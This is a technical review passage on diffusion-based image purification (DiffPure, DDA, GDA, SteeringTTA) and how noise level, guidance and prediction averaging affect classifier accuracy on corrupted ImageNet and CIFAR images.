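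Accuracy peaked at step 75, 100 or 150, depending on the attack. The peak was at step 150 for an attack that slightly warps the image, which Nie and colleagues consider the strongest distortion of the three. Their text gives step 75 for the attack that limits the change to each pixel value and step 100 for the one that limits the perturbation's Euclidean length. These two values appear to be swapped, because their main tests use them the other way round and they conclude that the Euclidean attack disturbs images least.

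For common corruptions, *Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) reports a small sweep of noise levels on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. The method, which predates DiffPure, adds Gaussian noise once, moves the image in small deterministic steps in the direction given by a denoising network, and averages the classifier's output over ten runs. The table gives the paper's noise levels rescaled for pixel values from −1 to 1, and the classifier is again WideResNet-28-10.

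| Treatment | Clean (%) | All corruptions (%) | Noise (%) | Blur (%) | Weather (%) | Digital (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 71.9 | 42.4 | 72.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| Denoise, no noise added | 90.6 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 73.1 | 86.4 | 78.9 |
| Add σ = 0.2, denoise | 93.1 | 76.3 | 86.9 | 68.6 | 78.9 | 73.4 |
| Add σ = 0.5, denoise | 86.1 | 77.5 | 84.7 | 75.5 | 78.0 | 73.4 |

Denoising without adding any noise gave the best overall accuracy. Almost all of the gain is on noisy images, where accuracy doubles, and the network can remove that grain without extra noise. Adding noise lowers accuracy by 7 or 8 points on weather corruptions and by more than 5 on digital ones. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the added noise doesn't cover corruptions because, unlike attacks, they have no limit on their size. On blurred images, accuracy drops at σ = 0.2 and recovers at σ = 0.5, possibly because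 the lower level removes detail while the higher one also lets the network replace some of it.

This sweep is limited as evidence about diffusion models because its denoiser isn't a diffusion reverse process. Yoon and colleagues also tuned the denoiser's step sizes separately for the version without added noise, which may be why that version has lower clean accuracy than the one with σ = 0.2. The sweep stops at σ = 0.5, which is about step 145 on the linear schedule, so it gives no evidence about t\* = 500.

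Guo and colleagues say that severe corruptions require a t\* of at least 500. They base this on the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images using a neural network's features. For four ImageNet-C corruptions, they plotted the FID between noised clean images and noised corrupted images at each timestep, and concluded that it typically takes more than 500 steps to bring the two sets close together. Like DiffPure's first theorem, this covers only how well the noise hides the damage, and t\* = 1,000 would do very well by that criterion. The plot supports 500 as a rough minimum for hiding severe damage, but it doesn't show that accuracy peaks there.

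On ImageNet-C at severity 5, DiffPure, which starts from step 150, lowered ResNet-50's average accuracy from 18.7% to 16.8% and ConvNeXt-B's from 45.6% to 32.7%. DDA, which starts from step 500, raised the original accuracies to 29.7% and 49.4%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of t\* either, because DDA also uses different guidance and these DDA scores average in the classifier's prediction on the original corrupted image.

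Sastry and colleagues report results for DDA without that averaging. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 17.9% to 28.4% at severity 5, a gain of 10.5 points, compared with the 18.1 points it lost on clean images. If every input is either clean or severely corrupted, DDA raises ResNet-50's overall accuracy only when more than about 63% of inputs are corrupted. ViT-B/16 handles corruptions much better to begin with, and denoising lowered its accuracy from 50.8% to 43.6% even though every image was severely corrupted.

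To avoid choosing a single t\*, they also averaged the classifier's predictions on the original image and on nine one-step estimates, taken every 50 steps from 50 to 450. With this method, ResNet-50 reached 27.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, nearly as high as with DDA, and lost only 4.7 points on clean images. This lowers the break-even share of corrupted inputs to about a third. ViT-B/16 still did better with no treatment, although the gap narrowed to 2.5 points.

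### Lost detail and the synthetic-domain gap

One reason clean accuracy can fall is that the noise has destroyed details that identify the object. *LoRID* (2024) expresses this loss as the minimum mean squared error, the smallest average squared error that any denoiser can achieve at a given signal-to-noise ratio. In its illustration, an image purified from step 200 keeps its meaning, while one purified from step 500 inevitably differs from the original.

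The other reason is the synthetic-domain gap, the accuracy lost because denoised images differ from real ones in ways that affect a classifier, even when people see no difference. Guo and colleagues call this source-synthetic misalignment and argue that it limits all methods of this kind.

Their test for it changes the classifier while keeping the images the same. They fine-tuned each classifier on 50,000 generated images that had been through the same noising and denoising. If the object is still recognisable but the image has an unfamiliar look, a classifier that has learned the look should regain its accuracy. If the identifying detail is gone, it can't. The results for Swin-B on clean ImageNet images were:

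| t* | Points lost by the unchanged classifier | Points regained by fine-tuning | Points still lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21.8 | 6.0 | 15.8 |
| 600 | 25.6 | 8.1 | 17.5 |
| 700 | 27.7 | 9.3 | 18.4 |
| 800 | 30.8 | 8.9 | 21.9 |
| 900 | 38.4 | 10.7 | 27.7 |
| 1,000 | 44.9 | 9.9 | 35.0 |

The accuracy that fine-tuning regains levels off at around 10 points, while the loss that remains more than doubles. ConvNeXt-B shows the same pattern, with fine-tuning regaining 5.5 of the 18.8 points lost at t\* = 500 and 9.2 of the 42.4 lost at t\* = 1,000.

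Guo and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion than these figures allow. They attribute the drop to misalignment rather than image quality because denoised images look no different from real ones at any t\* they tried. But a natural-looking image can still show the wrong class. ImageNet includes many closely related classes, such as dog breeds, and a small change to a muzzle or coat can turn one into another without looking odd. The fine-tuned classifier still loses 15.8 points at t\* = 500, which suggests that lost detail matters more than misalignment there, though some of that loss may come from misalignment that fine-tuning on generated images did not remove.

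Other evidence suggests that the gap is real. On ImageNet-C, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on images from a different diffusion model and gained only 0.7 points over DDA. Passing the same images through the denoiser used in the defence raised the gain to 2.8 points, so the classifier was learning something specific to that denoiser. With one image per class, which is too few to teach a network much about the classes, ResNet-50 still gained 2.2 of the 2.8 points, although ConvNeXt-T gained only 1.3 of its 2.8.

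The gap seems to explain most of the accuracy lost with Sastry and colleagues' averaging method. Including one-step estimates in ResNet-50's training images raised its clean accuracy under that method from 71.4% to 75.1%, within a point of the 76.0% it scored on untouched images. Less detail was missing to begin with because the average includes the original image and several lightly noised versions.

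Their results at higher noise levels are direct evidence of lost detail. At high timesteps, some one-step estimates from a photograph of a dog look more like buildings. They also trained classifiers on noised ImageNet images and tested them at random timesteps across the whole schedule. Accuracy averaged 33.8%, or 36.1% when the network also received the one-step estimate. The classifiers were trained and tested on the same kind of input, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the low scores.

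### Why the best level differs

How well the noise hides damage depends on the size of the damage relative to σ, so doubling the strength of the same pattern of damage requires doubling σ to hide it equally well. On the linear schedule, a starting point of step 150 moves to about step 266 for damage twice as strong, and to about step 405 for damage four times as strong. The added noise also destroys more of the image, so severe damage has a higher best t\* and a lower best accuracy. For an undamaged image, the best t\* is zero.

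The same noise level disturbs the coarse content of a large photograph less than it disturbs a small image. Averaging each 8×8 block of a 256×256 photograph gives a 32×32 thumbnail, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and reduces independent noise eightfold. At σ = 0.52, the thumbnail therefore has noise of only 0.065, while a CIFAR-10 image has the full 0.52. DiffPure's usual setting for CIFAR-10 is step 100 (σ = 0.34). To disturb the thumbnail as much as that setting disturbs a CIFAR-10 image, the photograph would need σ ≈ 2.7, or about step 457.

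The choice of starting step also depends on what the classifier has to recognise. Nie and colleagues use steps 400 to 500 for CelebA-HQ, a set of face photographs, which is about what the size argument predicts, but only step 150 for ImageNet images of the same size. Part of the reason is that the attacks on the faces were stronger, changing each value by up to 16 grey levels, compared with 4 on ImageNet. The tasks also differ, because deciding whether someone is wearing glasses depends on a large, simple feature, while an ImageNet classifier may need fine texture to choose among 1,000 classes. The diffusion model for CelebA-HQ also only has to generate faces.

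The face experiments isolate the effect of the task because they used the same images and diffusion model with two classifiers. Raising t\* from 400 to 500 lowered clean accuracy by 0.1 points for detecting glasses and 2.2 points for detecting a smile, while accuracy under attack rose by 1.2 and 3.4 points, respectively. A value of t\* chosen for one dataset or task may therefore work poorly for another, even when the amount of damage is the same.

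### The number of denoising steps

The number of denoising steps is separate from t\* and determines how finely the sampler divides the path from t\* back to zero. Guo and colleagues start at t\* = 500 and denoise in 50 steps of a 100-step schedule. Mistaking those 50 steps for t\* = 50 would give a σ of 0.17 instead of 3.4.

Within reason, the number of steps seems to matter much less than t\*. Nie and colleagues found that making the steps ten times smaller barely changed accuracy under attack. *Purify++* (2023) searched for the best starting level on CIFAR-10 at several step counts, and accuracy under attack hardly depended on the count. Both results concern small perturbations, so they are weaker evidence for large t\*, where skipping part of the schedule skips a bigger change in the image.

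*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) also treats the amount of noising and the number of denoising steps as separate settings, and adds a third, the number of times the whole cycle repeats. Each repeat adds fresh noise, so it can remove more of the picture even if t\* and the number of steps per cycle stay the same.

Using fewer denoising steps reduces computation, and some methods train a model specifically to work in fewer steps. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes one, Decorruptor-CM, which removes corruptions in fewer steps through distillation (training one model to reproduce another's results with less computation). With a single step, however, the output is the blurred one-step estimate, so the number of steps affects the classifier's input as well as the running time.

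## Can guidance from the corrupted image allow more noise without losing its content?

Hiding severe corruption seems to take a starting timestep of about 500, but that much noise also hides most of the image. Diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA) compensates by steering the denoised image towards the coarse structure of the input. Gao and colleagues chose coarse structure because they observed that an object's class depends heavily on it, and they let the diffusion model regenerate the finer detail.

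### How DDA steers the denoising

DDA measures coarse structure with a low-pass filter, φ_D, which shrinks an image by a factor D in each direction and then enlarges it again. With D = 4, a 256×256 photograph becomes a 64×64 thumbnail and then a soft, full-sized copy of that thumbnail. If x_in is the damaged input, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Add noise to x_in, up to the starting timestep.
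2. From the current noisy image x_t, take an ordinary reverse step to get a provisional image x̃_{t−1}.
3. From the same x_t, compute the one-step estimate x̂_0 of the clean image.
4. Filter both x̂_0 and x_in, and shift the provisional image in the direction that brings the two filtered copies closer together.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until t reaches zero.

The shift in step 4 is

x_{t−1} = x̃_{t−1} − w·∇_{x_t}‖φ_D(x_in) − φ_D(x̂_0)‖

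The gradient ∇ points in the direction of change to x_t that increases the mismatch fastest, so subtracting it reduces the mismatch, and w sets the size of the shift. The comparison uses the one-step estimate because x_t is full of noise, and a filtered copy of it would differ from x_in mainly because of that noise.

The default settings are N = 50, D = 4 and w = 6 for every corruption and classifier. N counts steps on the same 100-step schedule that Guo and colleagues use, so N = 50 corresponds to t\* = 500 (σ ≈ 3.4).

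By a rough calculation, the noised image retains only a faint trace of even the 64×64 thumbnail. Averaging noise of σ = 3.4 over 4×4 pixel blocks leaves a standard deviation of about 0.85, well above the standard deviation of pixel values in a typical photograph, which is about 0.52. Guidance supplies the thumbnail without added noise but nothing finer, so small details such as fur and lettering still come from the model. When Gao and colleagues ran the process on a clean photograph of a peacock, the output had detail on the left that was not in the original.

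### What each part contributes

The first version of DDA used a cruder kind of guidance. At each step it noised the input to the current level and replaced the coarse part of the sample with the coarse part of the noised input. Gao and colleagues tested the parts of this version separately on three ImageNet-C corruptions. They ran it without guidance, then with guidance but starting from pure noise instead of the noised input, and then in full. The accuracies below are for denoised images alone.

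| Corruption | Classifier | Noised input, no guidance (%) | Pure noise, with guidance (%) | Noised input, with guidance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic distortion | ResNet-50 | 24.5 | 30.5 | 35.6 |
| Elastic distortion | ConvNeXt-T | 25.8 | 37.0 | 40.5 |
| Glass blur | ResNet-50 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Glass blur | ConvNeXt-T | 15.0 | 23.7 | 23.6 |
| Shot noise | ResNet-50 | 19.5 | 32.0 | 37.2 |
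| Shot noise | ConvNeXt-T | 21.0 | 39.1 | 42.9 |

ConvNeXt-T is much stronger than ResNet-50 on corrupted images, but after denoising without guidance it leads by only 1.1 to 1.5 points, as expected if the noise had destroyed the features that a better classifier uses. With guidance, the lead grows to between 4.9 and 8.3 points, so the guidance must be restoring real content and not just making the images look more natural.

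Starting from pure noise with guidance also beats starting from the noised input without guidance in every row. The thumbnail evidently contains more information about the class than the noised input does. Combining guidance with the noised input adds another 3.5 to 5.2 points on elastic distortion and shot noise, but nothing on glass blur.

The later version replaced copying with the gradient formula above. Its average accuracy on ImageNet-C is 2.4 points higher for ResNet-50 (29.7% against 27.3%) and 2.8 points higher for ConvNeXt-T (44.2% against 41.4%). This may be because the weaker guidance lets the diffusion model depart from a damaged thumbnail, whereas copying would force the damage into the result. Other details may also have changed between the versions.

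### A second control on the same trade-off

Raising w, or lowering D so that the thumbnail is larger, returns more of the input, much as lowering t\* does. But a lower t\* lets through more of every frequency band, while guidance returns only the coarse bands, including any damage in them. Guidance therefore works best when the damage is too fine to appear in the thumbnail.

Averaging over 4×4 blocks reduces grain with a standard deviation of 100 grey levels to 25, and averaging over 8×8 blocks reduces it to 12.5. Fog that brightens a region by 10 grey levels also brightens its thumbnail by 10, whatever the value of D. Strong guidance at t\* = 500 can therefore keep the layout of a grainy photograph while removing most of its grain, but in a foggy photograph it restores the fog along with the scene.

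Gao and colleagues varied D and w on the same three corruptions. The table gives their accuracies for ResNet-50, with the mean of the three added.

| Setting | Elastic distortion (%) | Glass blur (%) | Shot noise (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D = 4, w = 6 (default) | 32.3 | 12.0 | 48.7 | 31.0 |
| D = 2, w = 6 | 22.2 | 9.5 | 50.4 | 27.4 |
| D = 8, w = 6 | 41.6 | 19.7 | 40.4 | 33.9 |
| D = 4, w = 3 | 38.0 | 17.9 | 48.2 | 34.7 |
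| D = 4, w = 9 | 27.8 | 9.2 | 40.7 | 25.9 |

On shot noise, stronger guidance helps up to a point. The effect is clearer with ConvNeXt-T than with ResNet-50: ConvNeXt-T's accuracy rises from 54.1% at w = 3 to 57.3% at w = 6, then falls to 54.4% at w = 9. On glass blur and elastic distortion, every increase in strength lowers accuracy, and going from w = 3 to w = 9 halves ResNet-50's accuracy on glass blur. A 64×64 thumbnail of a badly smeared photograph is itself smeared, so stronger guidance preserves more of the smear. A 32×32 thumbnail hides more of it, which is presumably why D = 8 does much better on these corruptions.

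Gao and colleagues argue that if D is too small, the corruption interferes with the sampling, and if it is too large, the filter removes the content. The results on elastic distortion and glass blur fit the first risk, and those on shot noise fit the second. On shot noise, even D = 2 causes no interference and gives the best score of the five settings. The diffusion model can apparently handle the noise left in the thumbnail, as one might expect of a network trained to remove noise.

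They overstate how well these results support their defaults. On these three corruptions, the default is a compromise that favours noise. Both weaker settings, D = 8 and w = 3, have a mean two to four points higher than the default for all three classifiers tested, though that doesn't prove they would do better on the full benchmark. On fog, where denoising removes little, strong guidance may be the better choice because it preserves more of the picture.

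*NADD* also pairs high starting noise with a correction towards the input, which keeps the output between a minimum and a maximum distance from the input. Its tests used adversarial inputs, so they don't show whether the correction would help with common corruptions.

### How much of the gain comes from averaging

DDA has one more component, which operates after the denoising. The classifier looks at both the original damaged image and the denoised one, and DDA averages the two sets of class probabilities and picks the class with the highest average:

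argmax_c ½(p_c + p_c^g)

Here p_c is the probability of class c for the original image and p_c^g is the probability for the denoised image. Gao and colleagues call this averaging self-ensembling. Suppose the classifier gives a foggy photograph 0.60 for "school bus" and 0.10 for "snowplough", and denoising makes the scene ambiguous, so the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.30. The averages are 0.40 and 0.20, so the answer is still "school bus". Averaging works because classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, and it fails when a classifier is confidently wrong about either image.

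These are the average accuracies on ImageNet-C at severity 5. The DiffPure scores for Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B come from Guo and colleagues.

| Classifier | No defence (%) | DiffPure, t\* = 150 (%) | DDA, denoised image only (%) | DDA with self-ensembling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 28.4 | 29.7 |
| Swin-T | 33.1 | 24.8 | 34.6 | 40.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3 | 28.8 | 39.3 | 44.2 |
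| Swin-B | 40.5 | 28.9 | 38.6 | 44.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 45.6 | 32.7 | 42.8 | 49.4 |

DiffPure is worse than no defence for all five classifiers, and the better classifiers lose more accuracy. All five score 10 to 12 points higher on DDA's denoised images than on DiffPure's. DDA also starts from noise more than six times stronger, and the ablation suggests that high noise alone would not have produced the gain, so this is good evidence that guidance allows more noise without losing the image's content.

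The case for DDA's denoising is much weaker when the comparison is with no defence. For ResNet-50, DDA gains 11.0 points, of which 9.7 come from denoising and 1.3 from averaging. For ConvNeXt-T, the denoised images score the same as the corrupted ones. For Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, they score lower. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy is 42.8% on the denoised images and 45.6% on the corrupted ones, and averaging raises it to 49.4%. So for the strongest classifiers, the denoised image is a worse input than the corrupted one and helps only when the predictions on both are averaged.

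Averaging the classifier's predictions on the original and denoised images helped DiffPure, but Gao and colleagues found that DiffPure with this self-ensembling still fell short of DDA without it. For averaging to work well, the prediction on the denoised image has to be reasonably accurate and has to go wrong on different images than the prediction on the original. DDA's errors do fall on different images, because it is strong on noise, where the classifier does very badly on the original, and weak on fog and contrast, where the classifier can often still recognise the original.

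*SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measured this by corruption family, using ResNet-50 and 500 images per corruption. Averaging raised DDA's accuracy on weather corruptions from 22.7% to 30.2%. It added less than a point on blur and digital corruptions, and lowered accuracy on noise by 1.3 points because the grainy original worsens a good prediction.

The rule for combining the predictions matters little. Taking the prediction with the lower entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) gives ConvNeXt-B 49.2% instead of 49.4%. Blending the pixels of the two images before classification is worse, especially for ResNet-50, which falls from 29.7% to 23.8%. Blending puts part of the damage back into the image, and ResNet-50 tolerates damage least of the classifiers.

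### Guidance from style, content and the classifier

A thumbnail of a foggy image keeps the fog along with the scene, so later methods try to guide the denoising with signals that better separate the two. In *GDA*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that DDA's structural guidance handles only high-frequency corruption, and replace it with three losses. At each reverse step, they compute the losses on the one-step estimate of the clean image and use the combined gradient to adjust the sample.

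- The style loss uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text, to pull the estimate towards prompts such as "real photo".
- The content loss compares patches of the estimate with patches of the input, using features from inside the diffusion network. It rewards a patch for resembling the patch at the same location in the input more than it resembles the patches elsewhere.
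- The marginal entropy loss brings in the classifier. It makes 16 randomly altered copies of the estimate (posterised or rotated, for example), averages the classifier's predictions over them, and takes the entropy of that average:

ℓ = −Σ_y p̄(y)·log p̄(y)

Here p̄(y) is the average probability of class y. The loss is low when the classifier gives the same confident prediction for all the copies, as it usually does for a clean image. At the end, GDA also falls back on the original image unless the classifier's entropy is lower on the denoised one.

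Tsai and colleagues did their main tests at severity 3 and added a smaller set at severity 5.

| Method | ResNet-50, severity 3 (%) | ConvNeXt-T, severity 3 (%) | Swin-T, severity 3 (%) | ResNet-50, severity 5 (%) | ConvNeXt-T, severity 5 (%) | Swin-T, severity 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.3 | 59.6 | 54.3 | 18.7 | 39.3 | 33.1 |
| DiffPure | 15.8 | 47.2 | 35.7 | 16.8 | 28.8 | 24.8 |
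| DDA | 38.9 | 63.3 | 49.7 | 29.7 | 44.2 | 40.0 |
| GDA without the entropy loss | 40.9 | 59.7 | 55.9 | 30.2 | 44.4 | 41.6 |
| GDA | 41.7 | 65.2 | 59.4 | 31.8 | 44.8 | 42.2 |

At severity 3, GDA beats no defence by 4.4 to 5.6 points, and its lead over DDA reaches almost 10 points on Swin-T. Most of that lead is suspect, because the severity-3 version of DDA took only 10 reverse steps instead of its usual 50. Tsai and colleagues compared 10 and 50 steps on a separate set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. ResNet-50 scored 37.0% with no defence, 24.2% with 10-step DDA and 42.0% with 50-step DDA. With fewer steps, the guidance acts fewer times, so its total pull is much weaker if w is unchanged. The number of steps may not matter much for an unguided method removing faint perturbations.

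Severity 5 is the fairer comparison, because the DDA scores there match those that Gao and colleagues published for the full method. At that severity, GDA leads DDA by 2.1 points with ResNet-50, 0.6 with ConvNeXt-T and 2.2 with Swin-T. Some of the severity-3 figures are also uncertain. The paper gives DDA's score with ResNet-50 as 38.9% in one table and 36.9% in another, and the undefended score of 37.3% lies between them, so it isn't clear whether the shortened DDA helped this classifier.

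GDA also helps less with low-frequency corruptions than its motivation suggests. With ResNet-50 at severity 3, accuracy on noise rises from 23.6% to 37.0%, but accuracy on weather corruptions rises only from 45.1% to 46.5%. The style loss could hardly help much with weather, since a foggy photograph is still a real photograph. The content loss has the same problem as DDA's thumbnail, because its reference is the corrupted input.

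The new losses also add settings to tune. GDA needs three weights, and Tsai and colleagues use different ones for ImageNet-C and the renditions. On the renditions, ResNet-50's accuracy ranged from 38.6% to 44.5% as they varied the weight on the style loss. Someone who doesn't know what damage to expect, and has no labelled examples of it, has no obvious way to choose these weights.

### Choosing among several samples

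A more basic weakness of the entropy loss is that it rewards a classifier for being certain whether or not it is right. Yu and colleagues give an example of how an initial error can get worse. A ResNet-50 classifier mistook a frost-covered fire salamander for a black and gold garden spider, a reasonable mistake given the markings, but had the right answer among its top five. After DDA amplified the frost pattern, the classifier answered "spider web", and the salamander was no longer in its top 25.

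Their method, SteeringTTA, keeps DDA's low-pass guidance but runs four samples in parallel and uses the classifier to choose among them, without changing any pixels. It starts by listing the classes that the classifier considers plausible for the corrupted image, adding them in order of probability until they total 70%. Every few steps it scores each sample's one-step estimate x̂_t with the reward

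r = (1−α)·log Σ_{y∈C} p(y|x̂_t) − α·H

where C is the list of plausible classes and H is the entropy over those classes. The weight α rises from 0 at the start of denoising to 1 at the end. Early on, then, the reward favours samples that stay within the original group of candidates, and later it favours samples that settle on one of them. A sample whose reward has risen gains weight. When a few samples hold nearly all the weight, the method discards the weak ones and duplicates the strong ones, and at the end it takes the sample with the highest reward. It then averages the prediction with that for the original image, as DDA does.

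Using the reward to choose among samples has an advantage over using it to steer one. Yu and colleagues also guided a single DDA sample with the gradient of the same reward, which brought no gain (31.0% against DDA's 31.1%). With a gradient ten times stronger, accuracy fell to about 18%, slightly below the accuracy with no defence, and fine-grained artefacts appeared in the images. Pushing an image strongly towards the classifier's existing prediction resembles an adversarial attack, and the gradient plausibly produced the same kind of meaningless patterns.

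The gain from choosing is small, however. SteeringTTA averaged 31.6% on ImageNet-C at severity 5 with ResNet-50, which is 0.5 points above DDA, or about 38 of the 7,500 test images. It beat DDA on each of the five subsets of 1,500 images, but on one by only a single image. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, and two of the four combinations of settings they tried scored below DDA. Before averaging with the original image, the lead over DDA was only 0.2 points. To achieve these gains, the method has to denoise four samples per image.

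They also ran a version that used the true label to score the samples, to see how much a perfect reward could achieve.

| Corruption family | DDA (%) | Gain from SteeringTTA (points) | Gain when the true label guides the choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 50.5 | 1.7 | 7.3 |
| Weather | 30.2 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| Digital | 33.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Blur | 14.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average | 31.1 | 0.5 | 2.4 |

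Even when the right answer is known, choosing among four samples adds only 2.4 points on average, and most of that gain is on noise. Where noise has hidden the details, they are filled in differently in each sample, and some versions are closer to the truth. On blur and weather corruptions, the four samples are usually all wrong because they are guided by the same damaged thumbnail. Better ranking can't remove damage that the guidance has put into every sample.

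## Which corruptions are removed, and which are left or made worse?

DDA's gain on ImageNet-C comes mostly from a few of the 15 corruptions. Yu and colleagues measured each type separately at severity 5 with a ResNet-50 classifier. The DDA scores below are based on predictions averaged over the original and denoised images.

| Corruption | Family | No defence (%) | DiffPure (%) | DDA (%) | Change with DDA (points) |
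|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Noise | 5.2 | 5.0 | 50.4 | +45.2 |
| Shot noise | Noise | 8.2 | 6.0 | 51.4 | +43.2 |
| Impulse noise | Noise | 6.0 | 4.4 | 49.6 | +43.6 |
| Defocus blur | Blur | 12.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 | +0.4 |
| Glass blur | Blur | 5.8 | 6.2 | 10.2 | +4.4 |
| Motion blur | Blur | 12.8 | 5.6 | 13.0 | +0.2 |
| Zoom blur | Blur | 21.2 | 9.8 | 23.4 | +2.2 |
| Snow | Weather | 16.8 | 10.0 | 19.4 | +2.6 |
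| Frost | Weather | 20.8 | 12.8 | 27.6 | +6.8 |
| Fog | Weather | 21.4 | 1.6 | 18.6 | −2.8 |
| Brightness | Weather | 54.8 | 42.6 | 55.0 | +0.2 |
| Contrast | Digital | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Elastic distortion | Digital | 14.6 | 18.6 | 34.2 | +19.6 |
| Pixelation | Digital | 30.4 | 24.6 | 47.8 | +17.4 |
| JPEG compression | Digital | 43.2 | 43.2 | 50.2 | +7.0 |
| Average | | 18.4 | 12.9 | 31.1 | +12.7 |

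The three kinds of noise account for about 70% of DDA's total gain. Elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression account for another 23%, and the other nine corruptions for the remaining 7%. DiffPure lowers accuracy on 12 of the 15 types and raises it by more than half a point only on elastic distortion.

Each figure comes from only 500 images, so one image is worth 0.2 points, and an accuracy near 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The changes on defocus blur, motion blur, brightness and contrast are only one or two images each, too small to be meaningful. The DiffPure column also needs some caution, because its average of 12.9% is well below the 16.8% that Gao and colleagues found on the full test set, while the other two averages are within 1.4 points of theirs. The two groups may have run DiffPure with different settings.

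The uneven pattern is well known. *Mint* (2025), which adapts vision-language models, describes generative restoration as good on some corruptions and poor on others. Elastic distortion and pixelation gain 17 to 20 points with DDA, so Tsai and colleagues go too far when they write that DDA adapts well only to noise.

### Noise, pixelation and compression

DiffPure is built on a denoising network but does not help with noisy images, probably because they contain more noise than the network is set to remove. In the ImageNet-C code, Gaussian noise at severity 5 has a standard deviation of 0.76 (with pixels from −1 to 1), which is more than the 0.52 that DiffPure adds. The variances of independent noises add up, so the noise in the image that enters the reverse process has a standard deviation of about √(0.76² + 0.52²) = 0.92. The network receives the timestep that corresponds to 0.52, so it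 removes roughly that much noise and leaves the rest in the picture as if it were texture.

At DDA's starting level of 3.42, the same sum gives 3.50, which is only about 2% more noise than the timestep implies. The input is therefore close to the noisy images the network was trained on. (The calculation ignores the clipping of out-of-range pixel values.) A high starting level thus solves the problem of unknown extra noise.

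Impulse noise replaces some pixels with extreme values, whereas the other two add a random amount to every pixel. DDA still does about as well on it. Each pixel is corrupted independently, so the added noise and the thumbnail's averaging over 4×4 blocks both suppress the damage.

DDA's settings happen to suit pixelation very well. At severity 5, the ImageNet-C code reduces a 224×224 picture to 56×56 flat squares. DDA's 64×64 thumbnail has about the same resolution, so it keeps nearly all the information left in the pixelated picture but loses most of the hard edges between squares. The model can then draw plausible detail inside each square. DiffPure lowers accuracy on pixelated pictures, probably because many of those edges are sharp enough to survive its weaker noise.

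JPEG compression is the mildest of these corruptions for ResNet-50, which still recognises 43% of the images without denoising. The size of JPEG's errors may also help explain DDA's smaller gain. JPEG works on blocks of at least 8×8 pixels, and heavy compression leaves whole blocks with slightly wrong brightness or colour. These errors are larger than the 4×4 areas that DDA averages over, so they pass through the thumbnail into the output.

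### Elastic distortion and blur

Elastic distortion at severity 5 shifts small groups of pixels by short, irregular distances, which makes outlines jagged. In a thumbnail a quarter of the width, the shifts are also a quarter of the size. The diffusion model then redraws the outlines from this nearly undistorted layout, and it tends to make them smooth, as they were in its training photographs. Even DiffPure gains 4 points on this corruption.

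Glass blur also shuffles neighbouring pixels, but it smears the picture as well, and DDA gains only 4.4 points, partly because the thumbnail that guides the denoising is smeared too. On the denoised images alone, Gao and colleagues found that ResNet-50 scored 12.0% with DDA's published guidance and 13.9% without any. ConvNeXt-T scored higher with the guidance (19.9%) than without it (15.0%), so the thumbnail contains useful information that ResNet-50 can't use.

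DDA barely helps with the other three blurs. The defocus filter at severity 5 spreads each point over a disc about 20 pixels wide, which is still about five pixels wide in the thumbnail. The guidance therefore keeps pulling the model towards a blurred picture.

This seems to conflict with *Ambient Diffusion Omni* (2025), which treats blur as one of the easiest kinds of damage to hide with noise. Its method trains diffusion models on low-quality images, using blurred ones only at noise levels that hide how they differ from sharp ones. Fog, colour shifts and loss of contrast need much more noise to hide.

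The two findings are compatible because a defence has to do more than hide the blur. The model must also generate the detail that identifies the object, and severe blur has already removed much of the information this requires. The model can produce a sharp picture of a dog, but it has little information about the breed. This doesn't matter for training, where the model doesn't have to recover a particular picture.

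DiffPure lowers accuracy on blurred images, from 12.0% to 2.0% for defocus blur. ResNet-50 must have relied on the faint detail that the blur had left, which noise with a standard deviation of 66 grey levels easily covers. The reverse process doesn't compensate by sharpening the image, at least not correctly.

### Brightness, contrast and weather

Brightening a picture leaves most of its detail intact, and ResNet-50 recognises 54.8% of the brightened images without any defence. Denoising has little to repair and still removes some detail, so DiffPure lowers accuracy by 12 points, somewhat more than the 7 or 8 it loses on clean photographs, while DDA leaves accuracy roughly unchanged.

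Low contrast is the worst corruption in the table for every method. ResNet-50 recognises 15 of the 500 images without help, 14 with DDA and 2 with DiffPure. The contrast corruption at severity 5 keeps 5% of the original contrast, which divides the picture's power by 400 in every frequency band. In the band model, when a normal photograph is noised to σ = 0.52, the picture has about 370 times the power of the noise in its broad shapes and 3.7 times in its medium-scale detail. For the low-contrast version, those ratios fall to 0.9 and 0.009, so even DiffPure's modest noise hides most of the object.

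Neither method stretches the contrast back before adding noise. Doing so should recover more than denoising can, though not everything, because an image reduced to 5% of its usual contrast range has only about 13 distinct grey levels.

Fog also lowers the contrast. The classifier recognises 107 of the 500 foggy images with no defence and 8 after DiffPure. After DDA it recognises 14 fewer than with no defence, a drop small enough to be chance.

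In Gao and colleagues' step-by-step images of the denoising, their model cleans up local damage such as Gaussian noise and pixelation but fails to recover the original from images with fog or snow. They suggest that the model may treat these images as natural, because ImageNet's training photographs could include similar conditions. This is plausible, because training a model to produce realistic pictures doesn't teach it to remove fog or snow.

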